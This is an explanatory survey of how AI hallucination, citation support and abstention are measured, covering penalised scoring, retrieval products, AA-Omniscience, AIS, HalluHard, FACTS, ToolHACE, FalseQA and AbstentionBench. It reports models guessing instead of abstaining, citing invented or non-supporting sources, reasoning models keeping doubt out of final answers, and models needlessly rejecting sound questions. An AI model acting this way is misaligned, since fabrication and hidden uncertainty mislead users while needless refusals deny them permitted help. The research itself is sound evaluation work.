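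When GPT-5-mini was told that errors carried no penalty and asked for its best guess, it stopped abstaining and reached 21.8% accuracy, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the first round had come from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge. Epoch AI's current instructions for SimpleQA Verified also invite guessing, which should remove the same distortion.

The main experiment tested whether different scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell in the table shows the score without the safeguard and then with it. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so k = 1.

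| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no rule in prompt | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Accuracy, prompt asks for best guess | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Net score, no rule in prompt | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Net score, rule in prompt | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

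The safeguard lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy grading, so a developer who looks only at that score would reject it. In the other three rows, it helps or at least does no harm.

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because it tests a different technique. Abstaining makes no sense when the prompt demands a best guess, so Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers. The third row also shows that the safeguard improves the score once each error loses a point, even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. Stating the rule also helped on its own, since all four models had a better net score without the safeguard when they knew the penalty for an error.

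Even when given the rule, the four models without the safeguard didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, which is lower than they would have scored by declining every question.

### Objections to stated thresholds

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, because real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold on a test and keep guessing everywhere else. A test without a stated rule could also check whether a model, without being told, treats a wrong drug dose as more serious than a wrong film date, but scoring this would require someone to assign a value to each harm.

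Training models to follow a stated threshold has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) accepts the diagnosis but objects that training with one fixed penalty gives the model one attitude to risk that users can't change. It reports that Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier attempt to train on thresholds given in the prompt, failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. Its method, RLEC, aims to teach the model to adjust to the threshold directly, without an outside rule that turns confidence estimates into decisions.

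Penalised scores also ignore hedges, as claim-by-claim scores often do. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues call their right, wrong and "I don't know" categories "a false trichotomy", though they consider three categories an improvement on two.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer. Better knowledge should give a model fewer occasions to guess, but the model will still need some way to handle the remaining questions, such as abstaining.

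### A penalty of four for retrieval products

Companies often connect a language model to a search system for their own documents, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The customer expects the product to answer from the documents or say that it can't. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) scored three such products with k = 4, which means a product should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

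Each product was asked the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified three times. Each had the same collection of 1,000 web documents, one for each question. A fourth system, GPT-5.4 with no documents, served as a baseline. Three language models from different companies judged the answers without knowing which product had written them, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time.

| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai | No documents |
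|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 28.6% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 34.0% |
| Abstained | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Score with k = 4 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 | −1.933 |

Having the documents mattered far more than the choice of product. Gemini was the most accurate of the three products but fell behind OpenAI on the penalised score because it almost never declined to answer.

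These results depended heavily on how Do Rosario and colleagues scored 18 questions whose answers turned out to be missing from the collected documents. They kept these questions and counted any answer as an error, even a correct one, because the product must have drawn on something other than the documents. Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. OpenAI answered in 12 trials and CustomGPT.ai in 9.

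Readers can undo this decision using the published counts. The next table shows, in brackets, the scores if true answers to the 18 questions count as correct.

| Penalty | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.925 (0.929) | 0.916 (0.938) | 0.840 (0.844) |
| k = 2 | 0.904 (0.910) | 0.875 (0.908) | 0.815 (0.821) |
| k = 4 | 0.862 (0.872) | 0.793 (0.848) | 0.767 (0.777) |
| k = 9 | 0.757 (0.777) | 0.588 (0.698) | 0.645 (0.665) |

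Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI leads at every penalty k and that CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at k = 9. Counting true answers as correct puts Gemini first at k = 1 and keeps CustomGPT.ai third at every penalty. Both results therefore depend on how 18 of the 1,000 questions are scored. A buyer who wants answers only from the company's documents has good reason to count those replies as failures, since the product ignored its source, but someone who only cares whether the answer is true does not.

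Even with the stricter rule, the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai at k = 4 could be due to chance, and OpenAI's lead over Gemini just misses the study's threshold for significance. The systems differ much more clearly in how they behaved on the 18 questions.

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product finished last of the three on the main score. They released their logs so that others can check the results. None of the products was told about the penalty, so the study measures how they behave as sold. The comparison is slightly uneven because only OpenAI's and Gemini's products were instructed to decline when the documents held no answer. CustomGPT.ai's product still declined most often, even though a limitation of its platform kept it from receiving that instruction.

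### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis applies a penalised score to many current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. It made one question about a contract law case answerable by adding that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020, and it dropped a question about the date of the last edit to the Python 3.13 documentation.

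The models answer without documents or search. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues propose, but the instructions give no confidence threshold, so each model has to set its own.

A language model then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton:

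- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain" without a figure counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers, the test reports three measures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

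The net score, which the firm first called the Omniscience Index, uses k = 1 and runs from −100 to 100. A model raises its score on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A partially correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention.

The grader was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched manual grading better than the alternatives the team tried. Changing the grader can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, scores rose slightly.

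At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but add that no real model refused every question. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, with 39% of answers right against 36%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. About 49% of its answers were therefore wrong, for a net score of around −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but it got only 16% right and about 22% wrong, so its net score was also negative.

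These differences complicate the argument that accuracy-based leaderboards encourage guessing. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same leaderboards, yet their models differed widely in how often they guessed. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to train against guessing, even if leaderboards encourage it.

Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions when it launched the test, according to its *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Developers could have trained on them, but there is little sign that this raised scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that, across 86 models, net scores averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

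### Reading a "hallucination rate" of 57%

Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, leads the revised test with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers (79 − 67) are wrong. The remaining 9% are partially correct or withheld. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 / (12 + 9), or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

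About one in eight of the model's answers is false. The rate is much higher, at 57%, because it leaves out correct answers and is calculated only over the questions the model did not answer correctly.

The rate can therefore get worse when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to two-thirds of the questions it now declines to answer or answers only partially, and nothing else changed. Its wrong answers would stay at 12% of all questions, but the rate would rise to 12 / (12 + 3), or 80%, making the model look much worse even though it knew more and was wrong no more often. The same caution applies to Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 91% on the original test.

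Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, and LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, have some of the lowest rates on the revised test, at 4% and 8% respectively. Both models rarely give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how much they know. At a rate of 8%, a model that gets 5% of the questions right would get 7.6% wrong and have a negative net score, while one that gets 60% right would get 3.2% wrong and score about 57.

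Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top net scores on the leaderboard, with 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting can't have scored above 64. Given its 4% rate, its accuracy is at most about 65%. It gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.2, but at most 4% of its answers are wrong, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

Which of the two is better depends on the use. Accuracy matters most to someone who can easily check every answer, such as a programmer who will run the code anyway. Someone who has just received an answer needs to know how often attempted answers are right. For Fable 5.2, this is about 79 / 91, or 87%, leaving partial answers aside. The hallucination rate is useful to an engineer who wants a model to detect when it should look something up. The net score suits a general ranking if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good.

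If errors do more harm than that, the same counts give a much lower score. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Fable 5.2 would score about 31 with a penalty of 4 and about −29 with a penalty of 9. With these answers, it would score below a model that never answers once the penalty exceeded about 6.5 points. It might abstain more if its instructions stated the penalties.

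## How is support by a source measured?

Many models now answer from web pages, uploaded documents or the output of other software. The evaluator can then check whether the source supports the answer, without having to find out whether the answer is true.

### "According to the source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Google later used for Gemini's attribution scores. A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [statement]."

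Many statements make sense only in context. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the model replies "he was 25 years old". An annotator first has to read this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". If the source gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and dates the album to November 1968, the reply counts as supported even though his age isn't in the source, because a reader can work it out from the two dates.

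Annotation therefore has two stages:

1. Annotators see the response and any earlier conversation, but not the source. They say whether they can understand all the information in the response.
2. If they can, they see the source and say whether it fully supports that information. One unsupported detail or misleading paraphrase is enough to fail the whole response.

Rashkin and colleagues at first hide the source from annotators, because those who can see it tend to fill in whatever the response left unclear.

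The published AIS score covers only responses that annotators could understand in the first stage, so it can overstate the performance of a model that writes badly. A small version of Google's T5 model scored 82.6% before training for a question-answering task and 87.9% afterwards. But annotators could understand only 43% of its responses before training, compared with 99% afterwards. Of all its responses, 36% were both understandable and supported by the source before training, compared with 87% afterwards.

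Google used nine full-time annotators, five of whom rated each response. Rashkin and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

| Task | Can I understand it? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in a conversation | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Chatting about a Wikipedia topic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Describing a table | 0.84 | 0.74 |
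| Summarising news | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Two of the paper's authors acted as experts and rated 50 responses from each of two tasks, conversation and news summarization. The annotators agreed with the experts less than with one another on whether the source supported a response. Alpha between annotators and experts was 0.54 for conversations and 0.61 for news. Their agreement on whether a news summary could be understood was no better than chance. The experts were stricter. For example, they rejected an answer about "John Mayer" because the source used only the name "Mayer", which could in principle refer to someone else.

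A true statement can also fail if the source doesn't support it. One response to the question of which musical features the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" was "the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical *Carousel*". The source, a passage about Liverpool Football Club, whose fans sing the song, names the musical and its writers but not the year. The year is right, but a reader couldn't learn it from that passage, so the response fails.

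A person wrote that response. People often add things they already know. Only 54% of the human-written news summaries that annotators could understand met the standard. The figure was 16% for human-written chat replies, many of which included opinions and personal stories. A low AIS score can therefore mean that the writer used knowledge from outside the source, not that the text is false.

### Citation recall and precision

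AIS starts with a source that the evaluator has already identified. A search assistant chooses its own sources and attaches them to particular sentences, so an evaluator also has to check whether each citation is in the right place. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use two measures:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
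- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

In one method, each sentence counts as one statement, and every sentence about the outside world should have a citation, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". Sentences about the system itself and questions to the user don't need one.

A citation that supports just part of a sentence counts towards precision only if no single citation supports the whole sentence but all its citations together do. Suppose a search assistant writes three sentences about Ada Verlin, the invented chemist, and cites four pages.

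| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Odense in 1952. | Page A gives only the city, and page B only the year. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| She studied in Copenhagen and won the Hartmann Prize in 1989. | Page C confirms Copenhagen but doesn't mention the prize. Page D is about someone else. | No | 0 of 2 |
| Her research changed how factories make glass. | No page cited. | No | – |

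Recall is 1/3, or 33%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. If the assistant had left out pages C and D, precision would have risen to 100% and recall would have stayed at 33%, but readers would have lost the page that confirms where Verlin studied. An assistant can also raise recall by attaching many pages to every sentence, but this lowers precision. Liu, Zhang and Liang combine the two measures in an F1 score, which is 40% here.

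They used these measures to audit four search assistants in February and March 2023. Each assistant received 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The 34 annotators also rated how useful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
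| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The best-known result is the average recall of 51.5%, but without YouChat the average is 65%. These figures describe products from early 2023 and are now only of historical interest.

The assistants with the least accurate citations received the highest ratings for usefulness. Liu, Zhang and Liang report a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and usefulness, but it comes from just four pairs of averages. They attribute the correlation to copying from web pages, which makes a citation accurate even if the page is irrelevant. For example, when they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited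 but didn't answer the question.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose an assistant writes that Verlin won the Hartmann Prize in 1989 for her work on glass. Its citation could fail in four ways:

- **Invented source.** The assistant cites an article that doesn't exist.
- **Real source, wrong content.** The article exists, but it names another winner or doesn't discuss the prize at all.
- **Partial support.** The article confirms the prize and the year but not the reason for the award.
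- **Missing citation.** The assistant names no source.

All four lower citation recall. The first three also lower precision, unless a citation gives partial support and another supplies the rest. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the two scores whether an assistant invents sources or misreads real ones. A reader can often discover an invented article with a quick search, but has to open and read a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim.

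Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measure invented and misused sources separately. Their set has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite sources in each of its three answers. (Programming answers rarely cite anything, so there a judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist.)

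For the other subjects, an automatic judge extracts claims that come with a reference and searches for evidence in up to five rounds. It can open web pages and PDF files and retrieve the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all. SAFE, the earlier checker, uses only the short extracts shown in Google's results, so it can miss evidence in a table or a footnote. The HalluHard judge checks whether the reference exists with the right details and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails.

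One failed claim was that SimpleQA gathers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference to the SimpleQA paper was correct, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

In early 2026, Fan and colleagues found these failure rates for claims about research papers:

| | Reference missing or wrong | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
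| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references. It was less effective against claims that the cited paper didn't support, especially for GPT-5.2. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

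A model may state a true finding but attribute it to the wrong paper, and the claim then fails just as an invented finding would. The 83.9% for Claude without search is therefore not the share of its claims that were false.

When models gave several answers in a row, hallucination rates generally rose from one answer to the next, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. A model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one, and Fan and colleagues argue that the model builds on its mistakes.

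Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate across all four subjects, at 30.2%. The rates for separate subjects are easier to interpret than this average, because the programming rate is the share of responses that contain an error, while the other three are shares of claims.

### Citations in law and medicine

The two subjects where a bad citation could do the most harm gave quite different results.

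| | Law | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% |

Search helped both models with medical guidelines, which publishers such as Britain's NICE put online. In law, it helped Claude somewhat but did not help GPT-5.2. Each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims from 100 opening questions, so GPT-5.2's increase of two points could easily be due to chance.

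To check the judge's verdicts, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten responses, which took about ten hours. The students agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The judge agreed with their shared labels on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search. On about 120 claims, the three-point lead over the OpenAI model amounts to roughly four claims, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain. The judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model.

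All ten responses were about research papers. Experts reviewed the legal and medical questions, but this comparison doesn't show whether a lawyer or doctor would accept the judge's verdicts on the answers. Checking those answers requires different skills. A court ruling often sets out the losing side's argument at length, so a model can cite a real case and match its wording closely while reporting the opposite of what the court decided. A clinician would notice that a recommended dose applies only to adults. A judge reading 1,500 selected words could miss either problem if the decisive passage isn't among them.

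The EBU showed with its journalists' ratings of news answers that professional audits are possible on a large scale. A smaller audit would be enough to check an automatic judge. Researchers could estimate the judge's errors in law and medicine by having specialists relabel a few hundred of its verdicts in those subjects, including verdicts of no fault.

### The FACTS suite and its judges

The overall score in Google's FACTS suite is the average of four test scores, but only one of the tests, FACTS Grounding, measures support by a source. The closed-book and web-search tests compare short answers with reference answers, so a model that searches gets full credit for a correct answer even if the pages it found don't support that answer. The fourth test uses questions about images and compares each response with a list of facts written by people.

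In FACTS Grounding, each prompt contains a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover subjects such as finance, law and medicine and can be tens of thousands of words long. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. As in AIS, a response fails if even one of these claims is unsupported. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

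As with FActScore, a model could score well by writing almost nothing. If asked why a company's revenue fell, for example, it might reply that the company "faced challenges", which the document supports. The judges therefore also check whether the response addresses the request, and an evasive response counts as inaccurate.

Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. We can reconstruct the counts from the precision and recall they published.

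| | Responses people accepted (252) | Responses people rejected (68) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 accepted | 183 | 22 |

Gemini accepted 35 of the 68 responses that people had rejected, about half. GPT-5 accepted about a third of them, but it also rejected 69 responses that people had accepted. Gemini agreed with people on 75.9% of all responses and GPT-5 on 71.6%, while a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 78.8%. Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to accepted and rejected responses, which is sensible because it penalises a judge that accepts everything.

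Gemini accepted 76.6% of the responses and GPT-5 accepted 64.1%, for an average of 70.3%, while people accepted 78.8%. The combined score was therefore about eight points too low on this set, even though wrong acceptances offset some of the wrong rejections.

In the grounding test's launch results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by four to five points. Models can favour their own output when they act as judges, and these four models come from the two companies that supplied the judges. Such bias can't fully explain the ranking, since two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, came last with 36.2% and 29.3%. Adding a judge from a third company would help show how much of the lead depends on the choice of judges.

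### Answers based on tool output

A model can also draw on tools such as a calculator, a database or a booking system. Most tests of tool use check whether the model calls the right tool with the right inputs. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at what the model tells the user after the tool returns a result.

Suppose a user asks when and where a meeting takes place, and a calendar tool returns "10:00, Room 4". ToolHACE has five labels for the answer:

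| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | "It's at 10:00 in Room 4." |
| Answer mismatch | "It's at 11:00 in Room 4." |
| Overgeneration | "It's at 10:00 in Room 4, which seats twelve." |
| Undergeneration | "It's at 10:00." |
| Missing tool | "It's at 10:00 in Room 4. Shall I email the others?", when the model has no email tool |

The last label has no close equivalent in the other tests described here. The offer makes no claim about the meeting, but it implies that the model can do something it can't.

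Many of the examples contain deliberate errors. In some, Ivanov and colleagues created a labelled mismatch by changing the tool's output and leaving the correct answer alone, which preserved the answer's style. They also collected 9,163 answers from four open models, in which errors arose naturally, and used other language models to label these answers.

Even so, in the first version, the wording or length of an answer could reveal its error. In the test set, 99% of the missing-tool examples contained an offer starting "Would you like", so a detector could have recognised them without looking at the tools. Overgenerated answers were also systematically long and undergenerated ones short. Ivanov and colleagues reworded the offers and added correct examples with the same wording and lengths. However, people who build test sets by inserting errors can only remove the shortcuts they notice.

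Ten people reviewed 50 examples each and agreed with the labels 90% to 97% of the time, least often for missing tools. Each example had one reviewer, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree. The reviewers also checked existing labels, which is easier than choosing labels from scratch and may have made them more likely to agree.

Detectors trained on other kinds of hallucination did poorly on ToolHACE, and training on ToolHACE examples closed much of the gap. A judge that works well on summaries may therefore need separate validation before anyone uses it on tool output.

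### Supported but false or misleading

AIS and the citation measures don't assess the quality of the source, so a model gets full marks for accurately citing a mistaken web page or a medical guideline that the publisher has since replaced. Rashkin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring source quality separately.

An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out. If a drug worked in one trial and failed in five, a model that describes and cites only the successful trial can again score 100% on both citation measures. AIS annotators must reject a response that omits important context, but they see only the source they are given, which may not mention the failed trials. Undergeneration in ToolHACE covers omissions, but only of information in the tool's output.

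Sentences that are each supported can create a false impression together, for example if a summary gives two events in the wrong order. AIS annotators judge whole summaries partly to catch this. The citation measures score each sentence separately, so they would miss such an error, but they show more precisely where an unsupported claim is.

Checking support also catches missing hedges but not unnecessary ones. A careful annotator should reject an answer that changes a source's "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain", but would probably accept the reverse, since the weaker claim follows from the stronger one.

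Measuring truth as well as support requires two labels for each claim. A supported but false claim suggests that the model chose a bad source. A true but unsupported claim, like the date of *Carousel*, may only need a better citation.

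## How is declining to answer tested?

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so a model declines only when it doesn't know the answer or isn't sure enough of it. Researchers also write prompts that no model should answer directly, however much it knows.

| Kind of prompt | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | How many eyes does the sun have? | The sun has no eyes. |
| Answer missing from the supplied text | What did this trial cost? (The attached paper doesn't mention costs.) | The paper doesn't say. |
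| Unknowable fact | Who will win the World Cup in 2050? | Nobody can know yet. |
| Underspecified request | My vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone for my dog. How much should I give her? | How much does she weigh? |
| Invented entity | On what date did the iPhone 9 come out? | Apple never released an iPhone 9. |

Tests of abstention usually count a correction, a request for the dog's weight and a bare "I don't know" all as declining, even though the first two are more helpful to the user.

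### Building prompts that have no answer

The best-known set of false-premise questions is FalseQA, from *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). Twenty annotators wrote questions with an obvious mistake, such as one asking for a piece of software developed by Edison. They explained each mistake, then changed as few words as possible to make the premise true, here replacing Edison with Bill Gates. The questions in each of the 2,365 pairs are worded similarly, which makes it harder for a model to recognise the faulty ones by their style.

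Hu and colleagues wrote their own questions because false premises in real questions are usually hard to notice, even for the people labelling them. Deliberate, obvious mistakes need little checking, but they also make the test easy. ChatGPT already handled such questions well when the paper came out. Older models failed them even when they had the relevant knowledge. For example, GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but when asked directly, it answered that tigers don't lay eggs.

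In later sets, the false premise is harder to notice. For *NeoQA* (2025), a language model writes questions about fictional news events. Each question contains one subtle false premise, and the model must also supply the sentence that contradicts it so that a checker can compare the two. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) gives search agents questions that take several steps to answer. The early steps are valid and lead to a person or thing, but the question then assumes something false about it.

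Dataset builders often make a question unanswerable from its text by deleting the necessary information. This is quick, but the question may still have an answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) dropped a modified version of Natural Questions from their collection, *AbstentionBench*, because people could answer many of its supposedly unanswerable questions without the text.

An annotator can confirm that one document lacks an answer by reading all of it, but can rarely read all of a large collection. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions from 245 Korean policy reports. Experts reviewed the questions, and the team documented its searches for answers to the ten it considered unanswerable. A failed search is good evidence that the reports contain no answer, but it isn't proof.

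To test whether models decline questions about unknowable facts, test builders ask about future events and unsolved problems. The label "unanswerable" becomes wrong once the event happens or someone solves the problem. Some labels also depend on the model being tested. Kirichenko and colleagues marked as unanswerable a set of questions whose answers had changed between October and December 2024, because the models they tested had been trained too early to know the new answers. A newer model may know them and would lose points for answering correctly.

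Test designers must judge how much a user can leave unsaid before a model should decline to answer. AbstentionBench includes questions that don't specify a country but leaves out similar questions that don't specify a time, because the questions without a time usually have several acceptable answers.

Questions about invented entities are the easiest to confirm as unanswerable, since the builder knows that the entities don't exist. However, such a question can still have an answer if the prompt supplies the facts. ALCUNA, a question set about fictional species, provides data on related species, so AbstentionBench treats abstention as correct only where those data are insufficient.

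### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a collection of 20, including three they had modified, with more than 35,000 prompts. Besides the kinds of prompt described above, the collection covers subjective questions and outdated facts. Each prompt has a label for whether the model should abstain. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of prompts requiring abstention on which the model abstained.

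| Model | Accuracy on answerable prompts | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 405B is about 50 times as large as the 8B version but abstained only slightly more often. Training models to reason step by step made them more accurate but much less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues report that abstention recall fell by an average of 24%, which is the mean of two drops of 28 and 20 percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the average drop is about 35%.

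The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, so the problem was partly that they didn't pass the doubt on to the user. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain accordingly. In AbstentionBench, instructions describing when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models.

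A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with people on 88% of the test responses, but its prompt included the label for whether the tested model should have abstained. If the judge relied on that label, the recall figures are too high. Such reliance probably doesn't explain the large drops in recall after reasoning training, because the same judge assessed both versions of each model.

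The large drops come from two pairs of models. In another family, Tülu 3, a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers lowered recall by only one or two percentage points. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer work supports a more cautious version of the finding. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning models are not consistently better on unanswerable questions, although training aimed at abstention helps. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning training can also improve abstention if it rewards efficiency.

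### Missed and needless abstentions

A test set made only of unanswerable prompts can detect only one kind of failure, answering when the model should decline. A set with 100 unanswerable prompts and 100 answerable ones can also detect unnecessary refusals.

| | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Model declines | 80 | 10 |
| Model answers | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

This gives two error rates:

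- missed abstentions = unanswerable prompts answered / all unanswerable prompts = 20/100, or 20%
- needless abstentions = answerable prompts declined / all answerable prompts = 10/100, or 10%

A model that always declines scores 100% on the unanswerable prompts, so only the answerable ones can show that it is useless.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tests a filter that blocks poorly supported answers. On 100 questions where every answer counted as an error, the filter blocked 98% to 100% of responses, but a system that always abstained would have scored 100%. Hintsanen notes that this test measures only whether the system abstains, and also ran a mixed test of 50 questions. Only ten of those were answerable, so always abstaining would have scored 80%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o without the filter or any instruction to abstain.

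FalseQA pairs questions that have false premises with questions that have true ones, so it can also measure how often a model rejects sound questions. Without examples to learn from, one version of GPT-3 identified 98.5% of the false premises but also rejected about 92% of the sound questions. The second figure can be calculated from the model's accuracy on the whole test, which was 53.2%. Half the questions had true premises, so overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves, and the model was right on 2 × 53.2 − 98.5 = 7.9% of the sound questions.

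Training can cause the same failure. Hu and colleagues trained an older question-answering model, MACAW, on FalseQA and also tested it on ordinary science questions. The third column below is calculated the same way as for GPT-3.

| Training | False premises caught | Edited, sound questions rejected | Ordinary questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 1% | 0% |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23% | 23.9% |
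| All training pairs | 88.8% | 15% | 12.6% |
| All training pairs, plus ordinary questions | 85.6% | 12% | 1.4% |

Adding ordinary questions to the training almost eliminated needless rejections of such questions, but the model still rejected 12% of the edited questions. A test whose answerable half contained only ordinary questions would have missed most of the remaining needless rejections. The best answerable prompts are therefore close copies of the unanswerable ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this paired design to AI agents, which have to decide when not to act.

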